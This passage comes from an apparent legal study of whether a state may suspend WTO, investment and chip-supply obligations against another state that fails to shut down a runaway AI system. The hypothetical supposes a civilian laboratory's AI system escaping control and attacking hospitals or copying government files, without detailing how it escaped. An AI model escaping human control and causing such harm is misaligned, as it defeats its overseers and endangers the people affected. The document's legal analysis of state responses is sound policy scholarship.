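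That reasoning has no obvious limit, because modern armies also depend on steel and electricity. Czechoslovakia complained in 1949 that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential". It lost the vote, but the members didn't define a limit in their decision. The US government has also described technological leadership as a national security imperative, but keeping a lead over a rival's whole economy is a different aim from keeping chips out of its army. Surveillance by civilian police falls outside (b)(ii).

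The United States would avoid these difficulties if each WTO member could decide for itself whether every part of the exception was met. WTO panels have not read the exception that way, although *The Battle for Semiconductor Supremacy* (Fowler 2025) calls it "on its face" the ultimate loophole in WTO rules.

### A civilian laboratory that loses control

Suppose the company running State H's data centre makes medical software and has never had a defence contract, but its system has escaped and is disrupting State A's hospitals. A has a strong reason to stop sending chips, but those chips do not supply a military establishment, even indirectly. Svetlicinii and Su likewise place AI that threatens cybersecurity outside (b)(ii) unless a military uses it.

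A would struggle to argue that the runaway system is itself an implement of war because it attacks networks. That phrase refers to things made for combat, and the trade A wants to stop is in chips. A would have a stronger case if it found that H's army rents a fifth of the data centre. It could then defend a ban on chips bought for the army's share, and perhaps on chips for the whole site if nobody could separate the two, but not a ban on chips for H's universities.

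Even if the chips have a military customer, A's demands could undermine its defence. A has told H that it will resume shipments once the system is off. If A's aim were to keep chips from H's army, the shutdown would make no difference, because the army could still use the next delivery. H could cite A's letters as evidence that the military argument was a pretext. A could avoid this by placing a lasting control on sales to military buyers under (b)(ii) and, in a separate order under the emergency paragraph, temporarily banning other sales until the system is shut down.

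The military-supply paragraph would also not help A justify its other economic measures. A tariff on H's machine parts, for example, has nothing to do with supplying an army.

For most of what A wants to do, then, it has to rely on (b)(iii) and show a grave crisis between governments. An accident in a private laboratory also fits that provision awkwardly. Kim relays the criticism that panels have neglected "actorless" threats such as pandemics and climate change, which endanger a state without anyone intending it harm. A loss of control over an AI system could be such a threat. As panels now read (b)(iii), A can point to H's refusal to act, but probably not to the accident alone.

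As a result, A could lawfully withhold chips from a rival whose careful laboratories work for its army. It would have much less protection under Article XXI if it withheld the same chips from a friendly country with a reckless civilian laboratory, even though that laboratory might be more likely to lose control of its system.

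## If no exception applies, may a state still suspend its WTO obligations?

If State H has wronged State A and none of the GATT's exceptions covers A's response, A has a good argument that it may still suspend its WTO obligations. But it should not expect a WTO panel to agree.

Suppose the runaway system in H copies confidential files from A's ministries, week after week, but leaves A's hospitals alone. H knows this and refuses to act, and A can prove that the refusal breaches H's due diligence obligation. The two countries otherwise get on, so a panel would probably see no emergency in international relations. A puts a 20% tariff on H's goods, well above the ceiling it has promised, and calls the tariff a countermeasure. H complains to the WTO.

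A wants to argue that international law excuses the tariff because H broke the law first. Whether A can use this defence depends on whether WTO members gave it up when they joined. Azaria notes that WTO agreements govern 98% of world trade, so without the defence A would lose much of its economic leverage over a state that has wronged it.

### Breaches of trade law

If H's wrong is itself a breach of WTO law, A cannot take countermeasures on its own. Article 23 of the Dispute Settlement Understanding (DSU), the WTO's treaty on disputes, requires members to use the DSU's procedures when they seek redress for such a breach. If H illegally blocked A's machine parts, A would need to win a ruling, give H time to comply, and then get the members' authorisation to retaliate. Trapp's *WTO Inconsistent Countermeasures* (2010) cites a 2000 panel ruling on an American trade statute for the view that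 Article 23 gives the WTO exclusive jurisdiction over these disputes. Azaria, who defends countermeasures in other cases, treats this point as undisputed.

Even this rule is under strain now that the Appellate Body can't hear appeals. In 2019 the European Commission proposed that the EU be able to take its own countermeasures for breaches of WTO law, and critics accused the EU of undermining the multilateral system.

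A therefore has to be careful about what it accuses H of. Failing to stop a dangerous AI system breaches no WTO agreement, so Article 23 as worded doesn't apply. If A's letters also complained that H was subsidising the laboratory's exports, H could argue that the tariff was redress for a trade violation.

### Mexico's soft-drink taxes

The leading case on breaches of non-WTO law arose from a dispute over sugar. Mexico believed that the United States had denied its sugar the market access promised in the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), and had then blocked arbitration by refusing to nominate panellists. Mexico responded with taxes on soft drinks and their distribution, along with bookkeeping requirements. USTR's *Tax Measures on Soft Drinks and Other Beverages* records that a WTO panel found that these measures discriminated against imported sweeteners.

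On appeal, Mexico relied on GATT Article XX(d), which allows measures necessary "to secure compliance with laws or regulations" that are themselves consistent with the GATT. It argued that NAFTA was such a law and that the taxes were meant to make the United States obey it.

The WTO Appellate Body rejected Mexico's reading of Article XX(d) in 2006. It held that "laws or regulations" means rules in a member's own legal system, not another member's international obligations. It added that Mexico's reading would also let a member use Article XX(d) to enforce WTO obligations on its own and so evade the DSU. Finally, it said that panels would have to decide whether the United States had broken NAFTA, which would make them "adjudicators of non-WTO disputes", a function the DSU does not give them.

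Mexico argued that its taxes fell within a GATT exception. It did not ask the Appellate Body to recognise countermeasures under customary law as a separate defence, which is what A would do. The Appellate Body also declined to say whether, in other circumstances, a legal obstacle might prevent a panel from ruling on a claim. *Soda Pop!* (2006), a blog post written when the report came out, took it at first glance as a definitive refusal to apply any international law from outside the WTO. That reading is natural, but it goes further than the case required.

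The Appellate Body's reasons do not all count equally against A. The meaning of "laws or regulations" is irrelevant to a defence that doesn't rely on Article XX(d). The worry about evading the DSU is also weaker. The phrase "laws or regulations" doesn't distinguish trade treaties from other treaties, so Mexico's reading would have covered both. The customary defence is narrower, because Article 23 already rules it out for breaches of WTO law.

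But the objection that panels can't judge non-WTO disputes applies fully to A. To excuse A's tariff, a panel would have to decide whether H owed A due diligence over an AI system and failed to exercise it, a question further from trade law than anything in NAFTA.

### Did WTO members give up the right?

The general rules on state responsibility apply unless states have replaced them with special ones. Azaria argues that special rules replace the general ones only if they overlap in subject matter and states discernibly intended to depart from the general rules. The International Law Commission's commentary is a little looser, since an actual inconsistency between the rules can be enough. Azaria would require clear evidence, because otherwise we would have to conclude that more than 160 states silently gave up one of their main ways of enforcing international law, including the bans on genocide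 and aggression.

In a 1991 article that Azaria sets out to rebut, Michael Hahn argued that the security exception in GATT Article XXI had superseded countermeasures, and that unilateral trade measures would endanger stability in economic relations. The rationale is reasonable, since the drafters listed only a few circumstances in which security could interrupt trade.

Azaria replies that Article XXI protects the security of the state that invokes it, while a countermeasure can enforce the law even when nobody's security is in danger. If H illegally seized a merchant ship flying A's flag, H would have clearly wronged A, but A's territory and population would be safe, so Article XXI wouldn't help. If H committed genocide against its own people, most distant states would be in the same position. On Hahn's view, none of them could suspend trade obligations to H in response.

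She also cites a 2007 decision in an investment case, CMS v Argentina. The committee reviewing the award held that a treaty's security clause and the customary plea of necessity were separate rules with different conditions, although a state might invoke either in the same crisis.

One difficulty for Azaria is that Article XXI may excuse a breach, just as a countermeasure does. In the dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia, the panel looked for a breach before considering the security exception, which suggests that it saw the exception that way. Azaria answers that the parties had asked for that order. She adds that a shared function can't be enough to displace countermeasures, because otherwise the health and environmental exceptions in Article XX would have displaced them too.

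The list in Article XXI would keep nearly all its force even if countermeasures remained available, because most political disputes involve no breach of international law and so could never support a countermeasure. The best version of Hahn's argument, that the drafters kept the list short to keep other political disputes out of trade, therefore does not show that countermeasures are excluded.

Azaria also predicts that states denied countermeasures would stretch the security exception to justify the same measures. That would be worse for everyone else, since a state using Article XXI does not have to keep its response proportionate or aim it only at the wrongdoer. The prediction is plausible but hard to test. The best-known attempt to stretch the exception, the American steel tariffs of 2018, was not a response to any alleged wrong outside trade law.

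### What governments said under the GATT

Lorand Bartels argued in 2002 that the history of the GATT weighed against a right to take countermeasures. According to Azaria, he noted that states had invoked the security exception where they could have pleaded countermeasures, which implied that they thought they no longer had the general right to take them.

Two old disputes bear on this question. In 1974 West Germany restricted landings of Icelandic fish in its ports during a conflict over Iceland's claim to exclusive fishing waters. Iceland complained to the GATT Council. Germany said it was taking countermeasures because Iceland had violated the freedom of the high seas, the ban on the use of force and a judgment of the International Court of Justice. It did not mention Article XXI. Germany argued that if the landing restrictions were a lawful countermeasure, they "could not be illegal under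 the GATT". Iceland replied that the GATT could concern itself only with its own rules.

No other government took a position, so Azaria concludes that the two statements cancel each other out. That seems fair, though it may slightly understate the support for A's position. Germany claimed in the GATT Council the same right that A would claim, and the only government to deny that Germany had it was the target of Germany's measures.

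The Falklands dispute is more ambiguous. In 1982 the European Economic Community, Australia and Canada restricted imports from Argentina after it invaded the Falkland Islands. Argentina objected that a government relying on Article XXI had to give national security reasons. The Community answered that it had acted on its "inherent rights", which Article XXI reflected, and that it did not have to justify the measures or seek approval. New Zealand also spoke of an inherent right.

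Azaria reads this as some evidence that governments thought they had rights beyond the text of Article XXI. But nobody used the word "countermeasure", and "inherent rights" could equally mean a state's broad right to protect its security, which is close to the American reading of Article XXI today.

In November 1982 the GATT's members adopted a declaration undertaking to abstain from trade restrictions "for reasons of a non-economic character, not consistent with the General Agreement". This is the best evidence for Bartels's position, because the words seem to cover countermeasures for wrongs outside trade law. Azaria accepts that they do, but replies that the undertaking belonged to a work programme for the 1980s, that governments later cited it against economic coercion rather than countermeasures, and that it is only a secondary aid to interpreting the 1994 WTO agreements. When the European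 Community restricted trade with Yugoslavia over its civil war, only Yugoslavia invoked the declaration.

Bartels also relied on the Havana Charter of 1948, the founding treaty of a planned International Trade Organization that never came into existence. During the negotiations, South Africa proposed clarifying that one article did not permit "unilateral use of sanctions". Azaria points out that nobody accepted or rejected the proposal, and that it came after states had agreed the GATT. The proposal is therefore weak evidence of what the other states wanted.

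The record doesn't show whether GATT members agreed to give up countermeasures or keep them. Displacing countermeasures has such large consequences that it should require clear evidence, and if it does, Azaria has the better argument on this point.

### Who would hear the defence?

Even if A has kept its right, it might have no WTO forum in which to invoke it. The trade lawyer Frieder Roessler argues that the DSU's drafters limited panels to claims and defences based on the WTO agreements. Where members wanted outside law to prevail, they said so, as they did for rights under the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty. On this view, members should bring in other law as legislators, rather than leaving panels to do so.

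Azaria thinks that panels must be able to consider the defence. H's complaint would be about a tariff, which falls within WTO law, and the panel would consider due diligence only to decide whether the tariff was lawful. If panels refused to consider the defence, they would condemn conduct that general international law permits, and the losing state would have little reason to comply. She says the panel should suspend its proceedings if another tribunal is already deciding whether H broke its duty.

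She relies on DSU Article 11, which tells panels to make "such other findings" as will help WTO members rule on a dispute. This is a weak basis, because the WTO agreements must provide for those rulings, and other articles of the DSU forbid panels to add to or diminish members' rights under the agreements. H would say that excusing A's tariff diminished H's rights.

Panels have sometimes applied general international law, such as the principle that states must perform treaties in good faith. Azaria lists several examples, but none involves a panel excusing a breach because the other side had committed a wrong outside trade law.

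Ventouratou, in *The Law on State Responsibility and the World Trade Organization*, observes that the limits of panels' jurisdiction and the law they may apply remain unclear despite an extensive literature. The Appellate Body could have clarified its 2006 ruling, but it no longer functions. A panel hearing A's case would probably follow the ruling because it is the closest authority.

A would then lose at the WTO even if its tariff were a lawful countermeasure. The two states could avoid this odd result by agreeing to widen the panel's mandate, which Azaria notes the DSU allows, or by taking the whole dispute to the ICJ. Widening the mandate needs H's consent, and so does going to the ICJ unless H has already accepted the Court's jurisdiction.

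### The Gulf states' two defences

Qatar's dispute with its neighbours is the closest thing to a real test, because the same governments used different defences in different forums. After breaking off relations with Qatar in 2017, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates restricted Qatari aviation, and Qatar complained to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). The four states then argued before the International Court of Justice that the restrictions were lawful countermeasures because Qatar had broken its obligations on terrorism, and that the ICAO Council, as an aviation body, therefore had no jurisdiction.

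The Court disagreed in 2020, holding that the prospect of a countermeasures defence did not in itself affect the Council's jurisdiction. This supports Azaria's argument, since a WTO panel, much like the ICAO Council, is a specialised body whose cases may depend on law outside its speciality. The comparison isn't perfect, because the DSU more tightly limits the law that panels apply. The Court also did not decide whether the restrictions were lawful countermeasures.

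Qatar also brought WTO complaints against Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and the Emirates. All three invoked the security exceptions, and Azaria found no sign that Saudi Arabia raised countermeasures before the panel that ruled on its case.

Bartels's reasoning would make this silence evidence that the defence no longer exists at the WTO. A simpler explanation is that the security exception was easier to use, since Saudi Arabia did not have to prove that Qatar had financed terrorists. Azaria's general answer to Bartels, that a state should not have to invoke every right on every occasion to keep it, also applies. Still, Saudi Arabia lost on its failure to prosecute the pirates who copied Qatari sports broadcasts, and a second defence might have helped there. Its lawyers may have thought that the 2006 ruling made the attempt hopeless.

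### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

The EU has gone further than any of the Gulf states by putting countermeasures into legislation. *Regulation (EU) 2023/2675*, known as the Anti-Coercion Instrument, applies when a foreign state uses trade or investment measures to force the EU or a member state into or out of a particular decision. The EU may respond with tariffs, import and export restrictions, or limits on investment and public contracts. Under Article 8(4), the response may break the EU's international obligations to the foreign state, provided that the coercion is itself internationally wrongful. The preamble cites the ILC Articles as the legal basis.

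The list includes tariffs, so the EU evidently believes that the law of countermeasures can excuse breaches of WTO law. The regulation's preamble also commits the EU to using WTO dispute settlement "where appropriate", which leaves the EU discretion over when to use it.

Scholars disagree about whether the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument is compatible with DSU Article 23. A 2022 guest post on the IELP Blog, *Does EU’s Anti-coercion Instrument violate Art. 23 of the DSU?*, suggests that it may be, because the EU would be responding to a breach of the customary rule against intervention rather than of WTO rules. Eva Marie Egsmose's 2026 thesis treats WTO law as the special law that governs economic coercion and concludes that the EU's measures could violate Article 23, although an exception might justify some of them.

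The EU's case is harder than A's in one respect. Economic coercion usually takes the form of a tariff or an import ban, which often breaks WTO rules as well as customary law, so a response can look like unauthorised retaliation for a trade violation. A doesn't have this problem because H's wrong is letting an AI system run.

Jackson and Paddeu (2025) raise a different objection in *‘To deter and counteract economic coercion’*. If a foreign state coerces only one EU member, only that member is injured, but all 27 would collect the EU's tariff in response. They consider four possible justifications for the other 26, including that they act on the injured member's behalf or that the EU's special character permits it, and find none fully convincing. The same objection would apply if A belonged to a customs union whose other members imposed A's tariff for it.

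The EU has yet to test any of this. Jackson and Paddeu reported in December 2025 that it had never used its anti-coercion instrument. A month later, when the United States threatened Europe over Greenland, El Nuevo Día's *Qué es el “instrumento anticoerción” de la UE y cómo funciona* (2026) reported that most member states were still sceptical about using it and that activating it would take at least six months.

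A majority of the member states' governments must vote just to recognise that coercion is taking place. GTPO's *Putting a Price on Economic Coercion*, a policy paper of November 2026, argues that this vote blocks the instrument before anyone discusses a response, and proposes that the European Commission make the finding instead. Zurstrassen and Schaupp (2026), in *Europe needs new trade tools*, also see the obstacle as political. France and Germany now want a faster tool for retaliating, according to the Atlantic Council's *A French-German non-paper could be a turning point in EU trade defense* (2026).

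An EU member harmed by a runaway AI system in H could not use the instrument against H unless H also threatened its trade, because the instrument applies to economic pressure and H's offence is a failure to act.

H, however, could pass a similar law and use it against A. A's tariff is a trade measure designed to make H shut down a data centre, so it fits most of the EU's definition of coercion. The remaining question is whether it interferes in H's "legitimate sovereign choices". Under the EU's criteria, A would be helped by having acted on an internationally recognised concern and having made serious attempts to settle the matter first. The preamble gives peace and security, human rights and the environment as examples of such concerns. It doesn't mention AI, but the list is open. A would also argue that it is only asking H to perform an existing duty.

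The difficulty is that H's government would apply these criteria. If H is right that it owes A nothing, A's tariff is wrongful and H may take countermeasures against it, but if A is right, H's response is a second wrongful act. Without a court that both accept, each can go on raising tariffs in the belief that it is enforcing the law. The fear of unilateral action in Hahn's article and the 2006 ruling is justified to that extent, even if it isn't a good reason to read a prohibition into treaties that don't contain one.

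### What State A should plead

If H brings a WTO complaint, A should first argue that the measure breaks no WTO obligation, if it can honestly say so, then that an exception covers it, and only as a last resort that it is a lawful countermeasure against H's breach of due diligence. A panel is more likely to refuse to hear the countermeasure defence than either of the others, but pleading it in the alternative does not concede the other points. A loses little by including it, since a defence that fails before a panel may still succeed before the ICJ or an arbitral tribunal.

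A has to prepare its countermeasures defence before it acts, even if it expects to rely on the security exception. A countermeasure normally requires A to call on H to comply first, and A can't add that step once H has filed its complaint. So A should send H a demand that names the obligation H has broken and offers to negotiate. Its order imposing the measure should explain how the measure protects A and what H must do to have it lifted, so that the order can support either defence.

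A could also avoid the problem by suspending an obligation outside the WTO, such as one to grant landing rights under an aviation agreement. The 2006 ruling would not bar this, though Azaria warns that moving such disputes into other fields may damage cooperation there and escape the WTO's scrutiny. If A chooses a tariff, it should offer at the outset to let a panel or an arbitrator decide the due diligence question as well. H would probably refuse, but would then find it harder to complain that A had acted as judge in its own case.

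## May investment protections and chip-supply agreements be suspended?

State A can suspend a chip-supply agreement more easily than the protections it has promised State H's investors. If H has broken its due diligence obligation, that can excuse A for withholding chips from H. It probably can't excuse A for seizing a private company's data centre, because the company would bring that claim itself and argue that it had done A no wrong.

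### What A has promised H's investors

Most investment treaties require each state to treat the other's investors fairly and equitably, which tribunals have taken to rule out arbitrary or discriminatory conduct. The state may not expropriate their property without compensation, and it must let them take profits and capital out of the country. Usually it must also treat them no worse than its own companies. An investor that thinks the state has broken one of these promises can start an arbitration without asking its own government.

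Suppose HCloud, a private company from H, owns a $600 million data centre in A and 10% of A's largest chipmaker. If A freezes the shares, HCloud can't sell them or collect dividends, which conflicts with A's treaty promise to allow free transfers. If A forces HCloud to sell the data centre, that is expropriation. Paying full value might not make this lawful, because treaties typically also forbid discriminatory expropriation, and A would be singling out owners from H. If A just blocks HCloud from buying more shares, it breaches the treaty only if it has promised to admit new investments.

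A temporary freeze is less likely to count as expropriation. In *Cargill, Inc. v. United Mexican States* (2009), an American food company complained that Mexico had shut it out of its corn syrup market for more than three years. Using Cargill's own figures, the tribunal put the loss at between 33% and 79% of annual pre-tax earnings. It found no expropriation because Cargill had kept control of its Mexican subsidiary, the subsidiary's other businesses had continued, and the exclusion had ended. But Cargill won on other grounds, including discrimination, and received $77.3 million plus interest and costs, according to IISD, a research institute that follows investment disputes. A could similarly avoid a finding of expropriation and still have to pay.

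Terminating the investment treaty wouldn't help A quickly, because most such treaties have a survival clause that protects existing investments for another ten to twenty years.

### Three sweetener cases

Cargill's complaint was about the soft-drink tax that Mexico had failed to defend at the WTO. From January 2002 to the end of 2006, Mexico charged 20% on soft drinks made with any sweetener other than cane sugar. American companies that had invested in the Mexican corn syrup business lost their main customers and brought three cases under NAFTA's investment chapter. The other two were *Archer Daniels Midland Company v. United Mexican States* (2007), or ADM, and *Corn Products International, Inc. v. United Mexican States* (2008). ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre, administered both.

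Mexico told all three tribunals that the tax was a lawful countermeasure because the United States had broken NAFTA first in the dispute over sugar. This defence could work against a company only if the company was enforcing the American government's rights. If the rights were the company's own, it stood in the same position as a third state, and a countermeasure can't deprive a third state of its rights.

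| Case | Do investors hold rights of their own? | Could Mexico plead countermeasures against them? | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADM | Only a right to start an arbitration | Yes, but it failed to meet the conditions | $33.5 million |
| Corn Products | Yes | No | $58.4 million |
| Cargill | Yes | No | $77.3 million |

The ADM tribunal reasoned that customary law applied to countermeasures because NAFTA's investment chapter neither allowed nor prohibited them. It read the chapter's protections as promises the three governments had made to one another, with investors only as beneficiaries. Canada, Mexico and the United States had all taken that view in other NAFTA cases.

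Mexico lost on the facts. Its Supreme Court had held in 2002 that Congress intended the tax to protect the domestic sugar industry, and the legislative record contained only one brief reference to the dispute with the United States. The tribunal also found the tax disproportionate, since Mexico could have pressured the United States without harming investors. One arbitrator, in *Concurring Opinion of Arthur W. Rovine*, agreed with the result but thought that countermeasures could never suspend an investor's right to redress, even if that right was only procedural.

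The Corn Products tribunal found it counterintuitive that companies would sue in their own names, for their own benefit, to enforce rights that belonged only to their governments. Investors keep any compensation they win, and they may press arguments that their governments reject. In an earlier NAFTA case, a tribunal heard some of an American investor's claims even though the United States had argued that the tribunal lacked jurisdiction over them.

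Mexico argued that it would be absurd for an American company to be able to defeat a countermeasure that the United States itself had to accept. The Cargill tribunal did not find this absurd. International law already limits which countermeasures a state may choose, and a state narrows that choice further when it gives investors claims of their own.

The ADM majority's best argument is that all three governments that wrote NAFTA agreed with its reading. A treaty's parties normally have the last word on its meaning, but these governments took that position in litigation, mostly to limit investors' claims against states. The other two tribunals' view fits better with how investment arbitration works, but it isn't settled law, and treaties differ. *Sanction as Lawful Countermeasures in International Investment Law* stresses the "sharp divergence" among the three decisions.

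A should therefore expect to lose if it freezes HCloud's shares and its only defence is H's wrongdoing. Even a tribunal that followed ADM would probably have no power to decide whether H had broken its duty of due diligence, since H would not be a party to the case. Mexico tried to avoid this problem by arguing that a genuine belief in the American breach was enough, but the Corn Products tribunal required proof of an actual breach and refused to wait for another tribunal to decide the point.

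A's prospects are better in three situations:

- H sues on HCloud's behalf. The Cargill tribunal accepted that a legitimate countermeasure would defeat a claim that a government brought for its nationals.
- HCloud itself runs the dangerous system. A could then rely on the investor's own conduct and act under its ordinary laws on public safety, as it would against a company from A.
- H's government owns HCloud and directs its business. A could argue that such a company is no third party to the dispute. The claimants in the sweetener cases were private, so the tribunals did not have to consider this.

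A would also need to check who owns HCloud. If the company holds its shares through a subsidiary in State C, the subsidiary may be able to claim under A's treaty with C, which has done nothing wrong.

### Security clauses in investment treaties

Before considering countermeasures, A should check whether the investment treaty contains a security clause, because such a clause can defeat the investor's claim directly. Many treaties have none. The wording of these clauses varies more than it does in trade agreements, and two pairs of cases show how much the wording matters.

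The first pair arose from Argentina's financial collapse in 2001 and 2002, when the country ended the peso's peg to the dollar and froze or converted many dollar obligations. Its 1991 investment treaty with the United States allowed measures "necessary" for public order or essential security interests.

CMS, an American company with a stake in a gas pipeline operator, won $133.2 million from Argentina in 2005. The tribunal accepted that an economic crisis could threaten essential security. But it effectively applied the strict conditions of the customary-law plea of necessity to the treaty's essential-security clause, and it found that Argentina had other options and had contributed to its own crisis. In 2007 a review committee called equating the clause with the plea a manifest error of law, but it had no power to correct such errors, so Argentina still owed the money.

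Continental Casualty, an American insurer, lost almost all of its claim against Argentina in 2008 under the same clause. The tribunal took its test of necessity from WTO cases on GATT Article XX, asking whether the measures contributed materially to ending the crisis and whether Argentina had a reasonable alternative that would have harmed investors less. Argentina met this test except for one later restructuring of treasury bills, for which it owed $2.8 million. The tribunal also said that a state could rely on the clause before the country had collapsed.

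Both cases against India arose from its cancellation of a satellite deal. In 2005 Devas, an Indian start-up, agreed to lease satellite capacity from the commercial arm of India's space agency. The Indian government cancelled the deal in 2011, citing the needs of the armed forces, railways and other public services. Devas's Mauritian shareholders and Deutsche Telekom, a German investor in the company, sued under different treaties.

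India's treaty with Mauritius allowed any action "directed to" protecting essential security interests. In 2016 a majority of the tribunal held that India did not have to prove that the cancellation was necessary. It found that the clause covered the 60% of the radio spectrum that India had reserved for military and paramilitary use, but that India had expropriated the remaining 40%. The tribunal later ordered India to pay $111 million plus interest.

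The security clause in India's treaty with Germany covered restrictions only "to the extent necessary" for security. In 2017 the tribunal in Deutsche Telekom's case required India to show that the cancellation was aimed mainly at protecting security and was objectively needed for it. India had cancelled for a mixture of military and civilian reasons, which did not meet this test, so the clause protected none of the decision. Damages came to $93.3 million plus interest.

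Clauses like these suit an AI risk better than GATT Article XXI does, because they usually don't require a war or an emergency in international relations. A might therefore rely on one even if H's government were friendly and the system had not yet done any damage. Newer treaties often go further and cover any measure that a state "considers" necessary for its essential security. A would still have to act in good faith, but a tribunal could review little else.

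A's choice of target matters under the older wording. Suppose the runaway system has rented 60% of HCloud's data centre in A and is using it to attack A's hospitals. Cutting off that customer is plainly a security measure, but closing the whole site is harder to defend. A might have to pay for the part the system wasn't using under the Mauritian wording, and would have to explain why disconnecting one customer was not enough under the German wording.

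Freezing HCloud's shares in the chipmaker protects A only by putting pressure on H. A could argue that the freeze is "directed to" its security, but would struggle to show that the freeze is necessary. Its case would be weaker still if it froze a furniture factory because the owners came from H.

### Are real chip-supply deals binding?

The legal status of a chip-supply agreement depends on what the two governments agreed to. Under the Vienna Convention, a written agreement between states that is governed by international law is a treaty, whatever its title. In 1994 the ICJ treated the signed minutes of a meeting of the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia as binding, because they recorded commitments the governments had accepted.

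American law also recognises that governments sign non-binding documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department must send Congress both international agreements and "qualifying non-binding instruments". How the department classified a chip deal would be good evidence of whether Washington intended it to be binding, though it would not settle the question in international law.

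The best-known arrangement is the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership of May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* refers to "a set of joint commitments" but says only that the United States "will facilitate" cooperation, including a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, and that a working group will monitor progress. It gives no number of chips or delivery dates and mentions no right to withdraw or suspend. However, it is a press release, and the agreement itself may contain terms that it leaves out.

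Later events suggest that the United States kept control through its licences. The Trump administration issued its first permits for Nvidia chip exports to the UAE in October 2025, five months after the announcement, according to The National's *US approves first Nvidia chips to UAE to deepen AI partnership* (2025). The ambassador confirmed the first delivery in May 2026, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. In July the United States moved the UAE into a more trusted export category. In November, however, it introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going there, except in deals that involve only preapproved entities, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Such a rule would have been hard to justify if Washington thought it had a treaty obligation to supply the chips.

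The best evidence that the United States is legally bound to keep supplying chips is its statement, at the working group's first meeting, that its commitments were "ironclad". Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* reports that these included continued access to American AI chips. A state can bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the ICJ held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France's promise was definite, but the American assurance depended on the UAE's "demonstrable security compliance", so Washington has considerable room to stop deliveries.

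The Saudi arrangement looks somewhat more formal. On 18 November 2025 the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum of understanding on AI. The next day their foreign ministers signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which covers the supply of advanced semiconductors, according to AGSI, a research institute on the Gulf. International law presumes that foreign ministers can bind their states, so the partnership could be a treaty. Digital Policy Alert's *United States and Saudi Arabia announced strategic Artificial Intelligence partnership* calls it a "government-to-government framework", a phrase that fits a political understanding at least as well as a treaty.

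Later steps point the same way. In January 2026 the UAE signed the Pax Silica Declaration, an American initiative on economic security whose other members include Japan, South Korea and Britain. Such declarations normally state shared aims. In March the US Commerce Department said it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Gulf deals, according to The Business Times' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. The draft was an American export regulation, which Washington could change on its own. It might require buyers' governments to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees.

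The UAE arrangements include an agreement that the UAE Embassy calls binding. It accompanied Microsoft's 2024 investment in the Emirati company G42 and covers cybersecurity, export controls and responsible AI. Its title contains the word "intergovernmental", but Microsoft and G42 announced it as part of their partnership, and the US and UAE governments were consulted. If that description is accurate, the agreement binds the companies and gives the UAE no right to chips from the United States.

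Judging by the published evidence, the Gulf deals are probably political understandings that the United States carries out through export licences. If so, stopping deliveries would not breach any supply obligation and would be retorsion as far as those deals are concerned. But the UAE and Saudi Arabia are WTO members, so an export ban would still need an exception under the GATT.

### If A's agreement with H is a treaty

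Suppose instead that A has signed a treaty promising H 20,000 advanced chips a month for five years. H's refusal to shut down the runaway system gives A a reason to stop deliveries, but A should look first at the agreement's terms.

A withdrawal clause lets A leave the agreement without breaching it, usually after a notice period. If that period is six months, A could owe H another 120,000 chips in the meantime. A suspension clause would work faster if it covers H's conduct, for example by allowing a pause when a buyer fails a security inspection. A security clause might excuse an immediate ban, depending on its wording. If none of these clauses applies, A can use countermeasures.

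Countermeasures fit a supply treaty better than an investment treaty, because H itself would normally hold the right to delivery. In the closest precedent, a 1978 arbitration, the tribunal held that the United States could lawfully threaten to block some Air France flights after France had stopped an American airline from operating a service to Paris. The Corn Products tribunal distinguished that case because the air services agreement gave rights to the two governments rather than to the airlines. HCloud would likewise have no claim under the supply treaty if A stopped delivering the chips.

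A would lose this advantage if the agreement let H's companies order a fixed share of the chips and go to arbitration when A blocked them. The companies could then argue that they had rights of their own, as the sweetener companies did.

Deals that exchange chips for investment carry a similar risk. If H's companies built data centres in A because A had promised chips for their sites at home, they might claim under the investment treaty that A had treated them unfairly by breaking that promise. Such a claim would be stronger if A's officials had given the companies specific assurances than if A had only made a general promise to H.

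A could avoid most of these problems when it negotiates the agreement. It could make each shipment conditional on H shutting down any escaped AI system on request. It could also reserve the right to suspend deliveries immediately on security grounds and state that the agreement gives private companies no rights. A government that wants scarce chips may well accept such terms, and A would find them much harder to obtain once H had the chips.

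## How large may a countermeasure be, and what steps must come first?

A countermeasure must be proportionate to the wrong it responds to, and the injured state must normally demand an end to that wrong before it acts. Article 51 of the ILC Articles limits the size of the measure, Article 52 sets the procedure, and Article 50 lists obligations that State A must keep regardless of what State H has done. These rules matter only if A may use countermeasures at all, which is contested for trade obligations.

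### What proportionality compares

Under Article 51, a countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account the gravity of the wrongful act and the rights in question. According to the Commission's commentary on *Countermeasures*, this assessment covers financial loss, the importance of the interest that the broken rule protects, and the rights of both H and A.

The Commission chose this wording over the looser test in a 1928 arbitration between Portugal and Germany, which condemned reprisals "out of all proportion" to the act that prompted them. The Commission thought a negative test like that might give states too much latitude, so it isn't enough for A to avoid a grossly excessive measure.

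Proportionality also limits measures that A needs to succeed. A total embargo is not proportionate just because nothing less would make H give way, so A may be left with lawful countermeasures that are too weak to work.

### An airline and a river

In 1978 the American airline Pan Am wanted to fly from the US West Coast to Paris through London, where passengers would change from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727. France refused, arguing that its air agreement with the United States allowed such changes only on American or French territory. Pan Am flew anyway. On 3 May French police surrounded its plane at Orly airport and sent it back to London with the passengers still on board.

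The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration. It later ordered Air France to stop its three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles for as long as France kept Pan Am's service out. The order never took effect because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement the day before it was due to begin.

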